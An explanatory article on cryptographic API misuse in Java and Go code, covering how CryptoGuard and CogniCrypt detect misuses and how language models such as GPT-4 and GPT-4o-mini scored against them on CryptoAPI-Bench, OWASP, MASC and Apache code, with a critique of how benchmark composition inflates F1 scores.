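# Language models detecting cryptographic API misuse in real codebases

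## What cryptographic API misuse is and how static analyzers find it

Most programs that encrypt data, check passwords or open secure connections don't implement cryptography themselves. They call a library through its application programming interface (API). Cryptographic API misuse means calling such a library in a way that defeats the protection it offers, though the library itself is sound. Andersson and Monperrus (2026), in *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go*, define it similarly, as incorrect use that compromises the functions' theoretical guarantees. The program usually still works. Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022), in *To Fix or Not to Fix*, point out that a misuse may be valid code that never raises an error, so ordinary testing is unlikely to catch it.

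Cryptography can also fail through library bugs and mathematical breaks. A library bug is an error in the code that implements an algorithm or protocol, such as a signature check that accepts certain forged signatures. Misuses and library bugs are both implementation flaws, which programmers can fix by changing code. A mathematical break is an attack on the algorithm itself, and it works even if the code is correct. *CrySL* (Krüger, Späth and colleagues, 2017) cites a count of published vulnerabilities in which misuses far outnumbered library bugs.

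These categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Using the hash function MD5 to protect a signature is a misuse today because cryptanalysts found practical attacks on MD5 in 2004. Any list of misuses therefore depends partly on which algorithms have been broken, and it grows as more are broken. When a developer accepts an unsafe default, it's not obvious whether the developer misused the library or the library has a bug. For example, the JavaScript library crypto-js ran its password-strengthening function for a single round unless the caller chose a higher number.

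### Four misuses

The examples here are in Java, the language that most research on the subject covers. The first is a hardcoded key:

```java
byte[] key = "0123456789abcdef".getBytes();
SecretKeySpec spec = new SecretKeySpec(key, "AES");
```

Anyone with a copy of the program can decompile it, read the sixteen characters and decrypt whatever the program encrypted with them. Hard-coded signing keys are just as exposed. Andersson and Monperrus describe Kiali, a Go program that had a default key for signing login tokens. Attackers who knew the default could forge a token and gain administrative access.

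The second misuse is ECB mode:

```java
Cipher c = Cipher.getInstance("AES/ECB/PKCS5Padding");
c.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, key);
byte[] out = c.doFinal(message);
```

The cipher AES encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes, and a "mode of operation" determines how the encryption of each block depends on the others. Electronic codebook (ECB) mode encrypts each plaintext block P_i independently under the same key K, giving the ciphertext block C_i = E_K(P_i), so identical plaintext blocks produce identical ciphertext blocks. An eavesdropper without the key can see which blocks repeat, within one message and across messages. An attacker who can get text of their own choosing encrypted can also test guesses about the plaintext by comparing blocks. Cipher block chaining (CBC) hides the repeats by XORing each plaintext block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it, C_i = E_K(P_i ⊕ C_{i−1}),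 starting from a random block called the initialization vector. ECB's weakness has long been known, but the video-conferencing system Zoom used it until May 2020, as Wickert and colleagues note. The mistake is easy to make in Java, where a program that requests plain "AES" gets ECB by default (Olaiya and Nadkarni, 2025, *From base cases to backdoors*).

The third is a non-cryptographic random generator behind a security token:

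```java
Random r = new Random();
String resetToken = Long.toHexString(r.nextLong());
```

Java's `java.util.Random` computes each number from a 48-bit internal state by a fixed, public formula. A token like this one exposes the top 32 bits of two successive states, which leaves 16 bits of the first state unknown. An attacker who requests a password reset for their own account can try all 65,536 possibilities, check each against the second half of the token, and then compute the tokens the server will issue next for other accounts. Java provides the class `SecureRandom` for generating such tokens. Andersson and Monperrus report the same error in a Go security plugin for the Caddy web server, which drew one-time login values from a predictable generator and so allowed replay attacks.

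The fourth is a certificate check that accepts everything:

```java
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String authType) {
}
```

Java runs this method to check that a server's certificate is genuine when a program opens a connection under TLS, the protocol behind https. The method rejects a certificate by throwing an exception, so an empty method accepts every certificate. An attacker on the network path can then present their own certificate, decrypt the traffic, alter it and pass it on. *CryptoGuard* (Rahaman, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) found subtler versions in Android apps. One app ran the proper check and then ignored the exception, and another checked only whether a self-signed certificate had expired.

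### How CryptoGuard works

A static analyzer is a tool that checks source code or compiled code against fixed rules without running it. CryptoGuard, the analyzer that Rahaman and colleagues built, works on compiled Java and has sixteen rules, which include the four misuses above. Some rules need little more than a search, like the one for `java.util.Random`. Hardcoded keys take more work, because the constant and the call that uses it may sit in different methods or different files. Here is a condensed version of the example in the CryptoGuard paper:

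```java
String key = Context.getProperty("pass.key");
if (key == null) key = "defaultkey";
byte[] keyBytes = key.getBytes("UTF-8");
SecretKeySpec spec = new SecretKeySpec(keyBytes, "AES");
```

CryptoGuard first finds the call to `SecretKeySpec`, a constructor listed in its rule for keys. The rule marks the constructor's first argument, here `keyBytes`, as the value to trace.

The next step is program slicing, which traces back through code to the statements that determine a value. The third line sets `keyBytes` from `key`, and `key` gets its value on the first line or the second. If a value arrives as a parameter, the tracing continues in every method that calls the current one. If it comes from an object's field, the tracing continues at the statements that set the field. These statements together form the slice. Because the search starts at cryptographic calls and follows only what feeds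 them, CryptoGuard skips most of a large program. In CryptoGuard's evaluation, 46 Apache projects averaged about 400,000 lines of code and took an average of 3.3 minutes each to analyze.

The tool then matches the slice against the rule, which forbids keys that derive from constants. This slice contains three constant strings, but only "defaultkey" can end up as the key. "UTF-8" names a text encoding, and "pass.key" names the setting that stores the real key. A naive match would raise an alert for all three strings, and two of those alerts would be wrong.

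So the final step discards irrelevant constants, of which Rahaman and colleagues defined five kinds. Two appear in the example: descriptions of a variable's state, such as the encoding, and identifiers that specify where to fetch a value. The other three are positions and sizes in arrays and collections, constants of the wrong type for that use (such as a true/false value where a key is needed), and empty starting values that later code overwrites.

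CryptoGuard recognizes the first two kinds by the form of the instruction, not by what a constant such as "UTF-8" means. It ignores a constant in a method call if the program assigns the call's result to a variable, as in `keyBytes = key.getBytes("UTF-8")`, but keeps it if the call stands alone, as in `holder.setKey("abcd")`. CryptoGuard uses these rules of thumb instead of analyzing the called method, whose code may be missing or which the tool skips to save time. The rules can also discard a real key, such as the constant in `key = DatatypeConverter.parseHexBinary("6A5B7C8A")`. Rahaman and colleagues consider such conversions of fixed values unlikely in practice, and found none when they reviewed their Apache alerts by hand.

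Under the eight rules that look for constants or other predictable values, the five refinements removed 76% of the alerts on the Apache projects and 80% on 6,181 Android apps. Of the 1,295 alerts that remained on Apache code under all the rules, the team confirmed 1,277 (98.61%) by manual inspection. That figure needs some care because the team was checking its own tool and counted an alert as correct if the code broke the rule. *CRYLOGGER* (2020), which presents a tool that detects misuses while an app runs, found that CryptoGuard raised many false alarms in practice about misuses that can never occur at runtime. Both findings can be true because CryptoGuard does not verify whether the flawed code ever runs, which Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge and describe as a general limit of static analysis.

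Industrial tools also use data-flow analysis. Oracle's analyzer Parfait, the subject of *Industrial Experience of Finding Cryptographic Vulnerabilities in Large-scale Codebases* (2020), applies it to the arguments of eighteen error-prone Java methods.

Fixed rules work best on code written in the expected form. The old cipher DES is insecure, and every analyzer of this kind has a rule against it. But Java also accepts "des" in lower case, and Olaiya and Nadkarni describe earlier work in which some tools missed the lower-case name. A program can also assemble the name as it runs, with `"DE$S".replace("$", "")`. Olaiya and Nadkarni studied how such calls are written in real Android apps, tested popular detectors on 23 basic forms, and found 12 that no detector could handle.

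### How CogniCrypt differs

CryptoGuard's rules describe insecure code. CogniCrypt, by Krüger and colleagues, starts from the opposite end: its rules describe permitted usage, and any departure is a misuse. Cryptography experts write the rules in a small language called CrySL, one rule for each Java class. Shortened, the rule for `KeyGenerator`, the class that makes secret keys, looks like this:

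```
ORDER        GetInstance, Init?, GenKey
CONSTRAINTS  algorithm in {"AES", "Blowfish"};
             algorithm in {"AES"} => keySize in {128, 192, 256};
ENSURES      generatedKey[key, algorithm];
```

The `ORDER` line requires a program to obtain a generator, optionally configure it, and then generate the key. The constraints limit the algorithm and key length. If the program meets all these requirements, the `ENSURES` line attaches the property `generatedKey` to the result. The `REQUIRES` line in the separate rule for `Cipher`, the class that encrypts, makes this property mandatory for any key the class receives. A key built from a string in the program's source code never gets this property, so CogniCrypt flags the encryption without needing a specific rule against hardcoded keys.

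To check a program, CogniCrypt turns the `ORDER` line into a state machine. It follows each object from creation and advances the machine one step per call. It also traces backward to collect the values each argument might take. It raises an alert when a call is out of sequence, an object's calls end before the machine reaches a final state, a value is outside the permitted set, or a required property is missing.

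This design is good at catching omissions, because a rule that specifies the correct sequence of calls excludes any sequence with a missing step. Wickert and colleagues give the example of a method that prepares a `Signature` object and feeds it the data but never calls `sign`, so it returns no signature. The design also flags safe code that the rule's author did not foresee. Rahaman and colleagues, who were presenting a competing tool, complained that CogniCrypt raises false alarms by flagging any password that comes from a `String`, Java's text type. Wickert and colleagues count this as a genuine but minor misuse, because a `String` stays in memory until Java clears it, and an attacker with access to the machine could find it there.

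The two tools also differ in how they handle values they cannot resolve. CogniCrypt treats an unresolved argument as a violation. In 50 apps that Krüger and colleagues checked by hand, 19 of the 129 warnings about forbidden values were false alarms that occurred for this reason in obfuscated code. CryptoGuard's rules for constants produce a warning only when the tool finds a constant, so they do not flag an unresolved key.

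### Precision, recall and F1

Three numbers are standard for comparing detectors. Precision is the share of a detector's alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of the misuses present that it reports. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Automatic Detection of Java Cryptographic API Misuses*, by Zhang, Kabir and colleagues, gives the example of a codebase with 100 known misuses. A tool raises 120 alerts, of which 80 are correct and 40 are false alarms, raised on code that contains no misuse. Precision is 80/120, or 67%, recall is 80/100, or 80%, and the F1 score is 73%.

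The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector can't score well by flagging everything. Suppose a program has 1,000 cryptographic calls, 100 of them misuses, and a tool flags every call. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 10%. The ordinary average would be 55%, but the F1 score is 18%.

Measuring recall requires knowing how many misuses the code contains. Researchers can know this for a benchmark, a set of test programs in which they have planted or labelled the misuses themselves, but rarely for real software. Zhang and colleagues evaluated tools on a collection of real programs whose list of labelled misuses was incomplete, so they had to inspect the tools' reports by hand to calculate precision and could measure recall only against the listed misuses.

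### When the same call is harmless

Precision has a problem too, because the correctness of an alert can depend on what the program is for. Take this line:

```java
MessageDigest md = MessageDigest.getInstance("SHA-1");
```

SHA-1 is a hash function, which reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint. Attackers can construct two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. If a program signs the fingerprints of contracts, an attacker can prepare two contracts with the same fingerprint, get the harmless one signed and attach the signature to the other. SHA-1 is adequate for a program that uses fingerprints only to detect files damaged by a disk, because there is no attacker. Both programs call SHA-1 with the same line of code, and both CryptoGuard and CogniCrypt flag it in each program. CogniCrypt does so because its rule for `MessageDigest` permits only SHA-256, SHA-384 and SHA-512.

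Developers often respond that security doesn't depend on the flagged code. The developers of Apache Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large datasets, told Rahaman and colleagues that they use MD5 to check the consistency of stored blocks, in a setting that assumes no active adversary. Some uses of `java.util.Random` are harmless too. Zhang and colleagues reported one in code that randomly picks which other server to exchange status messages with, and the developers replied that nothing cryptographic depended on the choice.

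Wickert and colleagues use the term "effective false positive" for an alert that matches its rule but that no developer will act on. They reviewed a random sample of CogniCrypt's findings in open-source Java projects, and about a quarter of the `MessageDigest` findings were in code with no security purpose.

Some of these cases are vulnerabilities, however. The web framework Beego used MD5 to name entries in its cache. Andersson and Monperrus explain that this was recorded as a vulnerability because an attacker who produced two inputs with the same hash might overwrite a legitimate entry and have the site serve malicious content. Such a call is harmless only if nobody gains from creating a collision, which depends on the rest of the program and on who can send it data. Rahaman and colleagues doubted that a static analyzer could ever filter out these alerts, because doing so would require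 in-depth knowledge of what each project does.

### Using a language model instead

The basic procedure is much simpler with a language model. A researcher puts the code into a prompt that asks the model to look for cryptographic misuse, and the model returns a written verdict, which may include an explanation and a proposed repair. *ChatGPT's Potential in Cryptography Misuse Detection* (Firouzi, Ghafari and Ebrahimi, 2024) reports that refining the prompt improved ChatGPT's results. *Beyond Static Tools* (Masood and Vargas Martin, 2024) evaluates versions of GPT and Gemini, and also rates whether their advice was accurate and usable. Both papers compare the models with static analyzers on benchmarks.

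The model reads the code as text, as a human reviewer would, including names and comments that a slicing tool ignores. A variable name such as `checksum` or `sessionToken` is evidence of purpose, which is what the SHA-1 example depends on. However, the model may not trace a key back to its source, and it cannot do so if the source is in a file outside the prompt. *CRYPTBARA* (Cho, Yu and Woo) addresses this for Python by combining program analysis with a language model. Program analysis first traces where the arguments of each cryptographic call come from. The model then receives the code, the tracing results and a set of written security rules, and judges whether the call is a misuse.

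## Benchmark tests of language models against CryptoGuard and other analyzers

Most comparisons of language models with static analyzers run both on the same collection of Java programs, some with a misuse and some without, and count what each one reports. Most of the published numbers come from three studies. Firouzi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo. Masood and Vargas Martin tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, then added Llama 3.0 and Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Beyond Rules* (2025). Xia, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested five models in *Exploring Automatic Cryptographic API Misuse Detection in the Era of LLMs*, and GPT-4 did best.

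All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest is Claude 3.5 Haiku, from October 2024. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a 2026 model with CryptoGuard on these benchmarks. The scores are outdated as a measure of what models can do, but they still help show how benchmark scores arise and how they can mislead.

### The five benchmarks

CryptoAPI-Bench appears in all three studies. Afrose, Rahaman and Yao (*CRYPTOAPI-BENCH*, 2019) wrote its 171 test programs by hand to cover 16 kinds of misuse. They also worked on CryptoGuard. In the 40 basic programs, everything relevant happens inside one method. In most of the other 131, a tool has to follow a value through one or two further method calls (40 programs), through an object's field (19), through both (20) or from another class (20).

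Twenty more programs test whether a detector notices which path the program takes. Here is a condensed example:

```java
void encrypt(int choice) throws Exception {
    Cipher c = Cipher.getInstance("RC2");
    if (choice > 1)
        c = Cipher.getInstance("AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding");
    c.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, key);
}
```

One path-sensitive program in the benchmark has a method that initially selects RC2, an old, weak cipher. The program only calls this method with the value 2, which makes AES replace RC2 before the program encrypts anything, so the benchmark counts it as safe. All twenty path-sensitive programs are safe, and they make up more than half of the benchmark's 35 safe programs. The other 136 programs contain a misuse. Afrose and colleagues ran four static analyzers on the benchmark, including CryptoGuard and CogniCrypt, and none supported the path analysis needed to recognize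 the path-sensitive programs as safe.

The benchmark has grown a little since 2019. Masood and Vargas Martin used a version with 181 labelled programs, 144 of which contain a misuse. Xia and colleagues counted 184 programs.

ApacheCryptoAPI-Bench, a later collection from the same research group, uses real code from Apache projects such as Druid and ManifoldCF. The group found and labelled misuses already present in this code, and Xia and colleagues scored their models against 53 of them. The term "planted misuse" covers both misuses written for a benchmark and those labelled in real code.

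MASC, which Ami and colleagues published in 2022, tests robustness by rewriting known misuses so that the code looks different but does the same insecure thing. In one case, the program asks for the cipher `"AES".replace("A", "D")`, which evaluates to "DES". In another, it chooses DES when it generates a key, then gets the cipher name by calling `getAlgorithm()` on the key generator, so "DES" never appears in the call that requests the cipher. Xia and colleagues used 37 of these cases. Masood and Vargas Martin used 30, of which 29 contain a misuse.

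The OWASP Benchmark, from a nonprofit organization for software security, tests security scanners in general. Only 975 of its 2,740 Java programs concern weak encryption, weak hashing or weak randomness. Of those, 477 contain a misuse and 498 are safe. It is the only one of these collections with about as many safe programs as unsafe ones.

CamBench is a newer suite built to test detectors of cryptographic misuse. Firouzi and colleagues considered using it as their main benchmark but found no published results from existing tools to compare against, so they used 34 of its cases as a second check.

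### What counts as a hit

Masood and Vargas Martin prompted each model to answer YES or NO on whether the code contained a misuse, then compared the answer with the benchmark's label. Under this scoring, a YES for a program with a hardcoded key counts as correct even if the model based it on something other than the key.

Xia and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting an alert as correct only if it identified the root cause of the planted misuse. An alert with the wrong cause counted as a false alarm, even if the program did contain a misuse. This can't be judged automatically, so two of the researchers independently read the 11,940 reports from all models and settings and cross-checked their verdicts.

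Under yes/no scoring, flagging everything earns a low F1 score only when misuses are rare. In CryptoAPI-Bench and MASC most programs contain one, so a detector that always answers YES scores well. Its F1 score depends only on the benchmark's composition:

| Benchmark version | With misuse | Safe | F1 for flagging everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CryptoAPI-Bench, 171 programs | 136 | 35 | 88.6% |
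| CryptoAPI-Bench, 181 programs | 144 | 37 | 88.6% |
| MASC, 30 programs | 29 | 1 | 98.3% |
| OWASP Benchmark, 975 programs | 477 | 498 | 65.7% |

An F1 score of 85% on CryptoAPI-Bench sounds good, but a program that ignores its input would do better.

### GPT-3.5-turbo with plain and tailored prompts

Firouzi and colleagues began by simply asking GPT-3.5-turbo to assess the security of the code and identify any vulnerabilities. They submitted each of the 171 programs three times, because the model's answers varied, and grouped the results into twelve categories of misuse. They took CryptoGuard's figures from the results its developers had reported for the same benchmark, rather than running the tool themselves.

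With the plain prompt, the model's F1 score averaged 86% over the twelve categories. The researchers then studied its failures and wrote new prompts, which raised the average to 94.6%. The table shows the range of scores using four of the categories. Its last column gives the result of the flag-everything calculation for the same programs, based on the benchmark's own count of safe and unsafe cases.

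| Misuse | CryptoGuard | GPT-3.5-turbo, plain prompt | GPT-3.5-turbo, engineered prompt | Flagging everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictable keys | 76.92% | 92.43% | 95.00% | 82.35% |
| ECB mode | 92.31% | 91.89% | 97.44% | 85.71% |
| Weak randomness | 82.76% | 89.46% | 94.74% | 88.24% |
| TLS checks | 95.83% | 82.25% | 95.83% | 88.00% |

The model's largest lead in the table is on predictable keys, a category with only ten programs. CryptoGuard's precision and recall there correspond to finding five of seven misuses with one false alarm. If it had found one more misuse, its F1 score would have been 85.71%. CryptoGuard did better than the model on TLS checks, where it found every misuse. The model with the plain prompt found 78% of them and scored lower than it would have by flagging every program as a misuse. CryptoGuard also scored below that baseline on keys and randomness.

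Breaking the results down by program structure separates missed misuses from false alarms. Across all three runs, the plain prompt found 78 of 81 misuses in basic programs and 109 of 120 where a value passed between methods, but only 44 of 57 where the value went through an object's field. The engineered prompts raised these counts to 80, 118 and 56. On the path-sensitive programs, which are all safe, the plain prompt produced 54 false alarms in 60 runs, and the engineered prompts cut that to 19. Prompting could get GPT-3.5-turbo to check which branch the program would take, which CryptoGuard and CogniCrypt could not do on the RC2 example above.

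The engineered prompts told the model to act as a cryptography expert, broke each rule into simpler parts, included a few worked examples and asked for short answers. They also told it to evaluate calculations and conditions before judging. With the plain prompt, the model recognized that a salt of length 4 was too short when the code gave the length as `4`, but missed it when the code gave it as `keysize/64` with a key size of 256. (A salt is a random value that a program mixes into a password before deriving a key, so that attackers can't prepare a table of guesses.) With the new instructions, it caught both.

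Some of the guidance supplied knowledge that the model lacked. The model had accepted the ciphers IDEA and Blowfish, though the benchmark lists both as weak. In further tests on Stack Overflow snippets, it recommended PKCS#1 v1.5, an old RSA padding scheme that is open to a known attack. The new prompts listed such practices as forbidden, but they didn't fix every error. The benchmark treats fewer than 1,000 rounds of password strengthening as a misuse, and in one case the model correctly read the number of rounds as 1,020 and then reported it as less than 1,000. The F1 score for this category rose from 59.14% to 85.26% but remained one of the lowest.

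Firouzi and colleagues wrote a separate engineered prompt for each category of misuse, which gave the model an advantage over CryptoGuard. Each prompt specified in advance what kind of error to look for, while CryptoGuard applies all its rules to every program. Someone checking an unfamiliar codebase with these prompts would have to run all twelve on each file, and the false alarms from the eleven irrelevant ones would add up. The published scores don't show how many there would be.

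The prompts were also developed on the same programs used to score them, so the 34 CamBench cases served as a separate test. These cases came from areas where the plain prompt had been weak. The engineered prompts scored an F1 above 90% on them, so the improvement wasn't confined to the programs used to develop the prompts.

Memorization could also have inflated the scores. CryptoAPI-Bench had been public for about two years by September 2021, when GPT-3.5-turbo's training data ended, according to CryptoGPT, the online appendix to the study by Xia and colleagues. Firouzi and colleagues thought leakage unlikely because the labels are in a separate spreadsheet and a model that had memorized them would hardly have done so badly on iteration counts. Xia and colleagues found the benchmark's exact label wording in only 0.3% of their models' responses. These checks make it unlikely that the models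 were reciting answers, but they can't establish whether a model does better on code it has seen before.

Fine-tuning a model for the task gives a similar score. In *CryptoLLM*, Baek, Lee and Kim (2024) fine-tuned CodeT5, a code model, to work on program slices, and report an F1 of 93.5% on CryptoAPI-Bench.

### Why GPT-4o-mini led on two benchmarks and lagged on the third

Masood and Vargas Martin ran the static analyzers themselves, which makes their comparison cleaner. They used CryptoGuard, two versions of CogniCrypt and Snyk Code, a commercial analyzer. The table gives precision, recall and F1 for the newer version of CogniCrypt and the other detectors, with the flag-everything calculation added:

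| Detector | CryptoAPI-Bench: precision | Recall | F1 | OWASP: precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.2% | 97.9% | 87.6% | 48.9% | 100% | 65.7% |
| CryptoGuard | 86.3% | 83.3% | 84.8% | 94.2% | 91.6% | 92.9% |
| CogniCrypt 4.0.1 | 80.1% | 78.5% | 79.3% | 56.4% | 54.3% | 55.3% |
| Snyk Code | 75.6% | 64.6% | 69.7% | 48.9% | 100% | 65.7% |
| Flagging everything | 79.6% | 100% | 88.6% | 48.9% | 100% | 65.7% |

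On CryptoAPI-Bench, GPT-4o-mini has the best F1 score of any real detector. It missed three of the 144 misuses, while CryptoGuard missed 24. On the OWASP Benchmark, however, GPT-4o-mini scores 27 points lower than CryptoGuard.

GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged all 37 safe programs in CryptoAPI-Bench, all 498 in the OWASP selection and the only one in the MASC selection. CryptoGuard cleared 18 of the 37 in CryptoAPI-Bench and 471 of the 498 in OWASP. GPT-4o-mini's score therefore follows the share of unsafe programs, which is 97% in MASC, 80% in CryptoAPI-Bench and 49% in OWASP. It outscored CryptoGuard on CryptoAPI-Bench because most programs there are unsafe, and its F1 was slightly lower than that of a detector that flags every program.

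Masood and Vargas Martin offer two explanations for the false alarms on OWASP. The model tended to suggest best practices even for code without a misuse, and then answered YES because of its own suggestion. The OWASP programs are also longer than those in CryptoAPI-Bench, and the model's remarks became more general on longer code. The first explanation is convincing. Length can't be the main cause, because the model also flagged every safe program in CryptoAPI-Bench, where the programs are short.

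The prompt may be partly responsible for the false alarms. It opened by stating that the user wanted to detect cryptographic misuses, defined as "deviations from best practices" that an adversary could potentially exploit. Under a definition that broad, a model can justify answering YES if it can think of any improvement to the code. Xia and colleagues had already reported that the wording of the task made a large difference to the number of false alarms, so these results reflect the choice of prompt as much as GPT-4o-mini's ability.

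The other models were tested on far fewer programs: 30 chosen at random from each of the two larger benchmarks, plus the 30 from MASC. Llama 3.0 and Claude 3.5 Haiku also cleared none of the safe programs. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared any: two of seven from CryptoAPI-Bench, four of 18 from OWASP and the one in MASC. It also missed more misuses, including six of the 29 in MASC. In one of those six, the program converts the cipher name "des" to capitals before using it.

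Masood and Vargas Martin argue that F1 is the wrong measure for security work because missing a misuse does more harm than a false alarm. They also report F2, which gives recall more weight. GPT-4o-mini scores 82.7% on OWASP by F2, compared with 65.7% by F1. Their argument has some merit when a tool accepts some extra false alarms in exchange for extra hits. It doesn't help here, because F2 scores a detector that flags every program even higher than F1 does, although its alerts don't help developers decide which programs to fix. On CryptoAPI-Bench, Claude has the highest F2 score of the four models, 94.3%, which is exactly what a detector would get by flagging all 30 programs. The extended paper's own plots of hits against false alarms put GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Claude close to the line for random guessing.

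The MASC scores suffer most from this problem. GPT-4o-mini and Claude both scored 98.3%, the same score a model would get by flagging every program, because only one program in the set is safe. The written answers provide evidence that the yes/no labels don't. GPT-4o-mini correctly explained that `"AES".replace("A", "D")` produces "DES", which is less secure. Xia and colleagues report that, of 37 MASC cases, CryptoGuard detected 11, CogniCrypt 9, and SpotBugs, a widely used open-source analyzer, 22. Models also did well on these cases under the stricter scoring, correctly working out disguised values in 11 cases that involved string operations or indirect parameter passing. Language models seem to have been good at recognizing disguised values by 2024, although the 98.3% score doesn't measure that ability.

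Masood and Vargas Martin also rated the models' advice. They called a response "actionable" if it contained one of seven words, among them "should", "must" and "not". On OWASP, 83% of GPT-4o-mini's responses passed this test, but a sentence saying that the code does not use a salt would also pass, so the figure is weak evidence that a developer could act on the response. Their other measure required a link, a reference to a public catalogue of software weaknesses or corrected code. Claude met it in 47% of the MASC cases and GPT-4o-mini never did.

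Speed favored the analyzers. GPT-4o-mini needed 71 minutes for the 975 OWASP programs, CryptoGuard 11 minutes and Snyk Code 52 seconds.

### Guided prompts and self-checking

Xia and colleagues studied which ways of prompting language models produce reliable answers. They tested Gemini 1.0 Pro, the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, and two open code models, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. The scores here are from the study's first version, dated July 2024. *Beyond Static Pattern Matching?* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2025), the version for the ISSTA software-testing conference, still reports a best recall of nearly 90%, and CryptoGPT lists the same five models. Xia and colleagues revised the preprint again in March 2026.

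The researchers tested two prompts, each with and without a self-check. The open prompt asked the model to find any cryptographic misuse and left it to decide what counts as misuse. The guided prompt gave it a list of misuse categories.

The researchers gave the models each program five times, because a model can miss a misuse in one answer and report it in the next. They left the temperature, which controls randomness, at its default, since lowering it might have kept the models from finding unusual misuses. Asking five times also produces more false alarms, which a self-check is meant to remove. In the self-check, the model receives the code again with its earlier answers and reconsiders which reports are correct, without outside information such as what the program does when it runs.

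The results for GPT-4 show how much depends on the setting:

| Prompt | Self-check | Hand-written programs: precision | Recall | Apache code: precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | No | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Guided | No | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Open | Yes | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Guided | Yes | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

GPT-4's recall on the hand-written programs rose from 0.54 to 0.86 with the guided prompt and the self-check, which is meant to remove false alarms. Most of the improvement came from identifying the right misuse in programs where GPT-4 had already reported a problem. The scoring rule counts a wrong diagnosis as both a false alarm and a missed misuse, so correcting one also raises recall. With the open prompt and no self-check, GPT-4 scored 83 hits, and a recall of 0.54 implies about 153 planted misuses. It reported nothing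 for only four of them, which leaves roughly 66 wrong diagnoses. With the guided prompt and the self-check, it scored 137 hits, and the same arithmetic leaves only about seven wrong diagnoses.

Without the self-check, GPT-4 did worse than the older and smaller GPT-3.5-turbo, whose precision with the open prompt was 0.68. Xia and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 inferring more about the code. When a program used the obsolete hash function MD2, GPT-3.5-turbo flagged only the function. GPT-4 treated the program as hashing passwords and reported a missing salt, though nothing in the code involved passwords. The self-check removed many such false reports. In another program, both GPT models initially mistook a variable named `DEFAULT_CRYPTO` for a hardcoded key, but in the self-check they correctly identified its value as just the name of a cipher.

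The guided prompt helped every model. Before any self-check, it increased the number of hits on the hand-written programs by 19% on average, and the open prompt produced a third more false alarms than the guided one. A model working from the guided prompt's list of categories may overlook misuses that aren't on it, but in these tests the list added at most two silent misses. The list is also fairer than the tailored prompts for GPT-3.5-turbo, because the same list can go with every file and doesn't reveal which error the file contains.

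Even in its best setting, GPT-4 cleared only 17 of the safe hand-written programs, out of about 31 implied by the published counts. CryptoGuard cleared a similar share, 18 of 37, in the test by Masood and Vargas Martin. Many of GPT-4's remaining false alarms were on programs like the RC2 example, where a secure choice replaces an insecure one before the insecure one is used.

### Results on Apache code

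On real code the false alarms nearly disappeared. With the guided prompt and the self-check, the five models scored as follows against the 53 planted misuses in ApacheCryptoAPI-Bench:

| Model | Misuses found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 45 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 41 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| CodeLlama | 38 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 37 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
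| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 34 | 9 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The best static analyzers found 41 of the 53 misuses, and GPT-4 found 45. A lead of four is not much to base a general claim on, and no other model found more than 41. The models' advantage was mainly in precision. CogniCrypt's precision on this code was 0.52, so about half its alerts were wrong by the study's criteria.

The static analyzers missed misuses mostly because their rules had gaps. CryptoGuard had no rules for message authentication codes, the tags that let a receiver check whether anyone has altered a message. It also banned the cipher RC4 by that name but accepted it under its other name, "ARCFOUR". A maintainer could fix the second gap by adding one entry to a list. A language model already recognizes both names, which saves work each time a library or standard introduces another.

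The benchmark may also understate what the models found, because its labels follow the rules of existing analyzers. GPT-4 reported five misuses in the Apache code that fall outside the labelled categories, and GPT-3.5-turbo reported four.

Here the self-check cut GPT-4's false alarms under the guided prompt from 14 to three, but it also discarded three correct findings. One of these was a hardcoded key for an old cipher in Apache Meecrowave, a small web server. According to a comment in the code, the key was there for compatibility with TomEE, another Apache server, and GPT-4 withdrew the finding on the grounds that the code was meant for compatibility, not security. Xia and colleagues looked at TomEE's source and agreed that the key was intentional. The benchmark still counts it as a misuse, so the withdrawal lowered GPT-4's recall. Whether the withdrawal was an error depends on whether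 anyone relies on the key to protect something, which the label doesn't record.

File size affected the results more than any of these factors. The two GPT models found every planted misuse in files of up to 5 kilobytes, but as the files grew to 20 kilobytes, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 0.67 and GPT-3.5-turbo's to 0.47. CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder returned nothing for some larger files. GPT-3.5-turbo could process about 16,000 tokens (word fragments), yet it gave no analysis in two of five attempts on a ManifoldCF class of about 12,000 tokens. The models were also given only one class at a time, so they could not trace a key into another file.

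## The errors that models and static analyzers make

Xia and colleagues read all 11,940 model reports by hand, which let them identify what caused the errors. In their best setting, which combined the guided prompt with the self-check, the five models still produced about 230 false alarms. Wrong cryptographic knowledge caused 41.3% of these, and misreading the code caused 55.2%. The table divides the misreadings into five types.

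| Cause | Share of all false alarms |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong cryptographic knowledge | 41.3% |
| Misread code: ignoring which path the program takes | 34.8% |
| Misread code: overlooking a safeguard | 8.3% |
| Misread code: advice that doesn't fit the program | 6.5% |
| Misread code: relevant code is in another file | 3.9% |
| Misread code: taking an ordinary variable for a secret | 1.3% |
| Hallucinations and refusals to answer | 3.4% |

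These shares reflect CryptoAPI-Bench more than real software. By the study's counts, about five in six of the false alarms came from hand-written programs, and all five models together raised only 36 on the Apache code.

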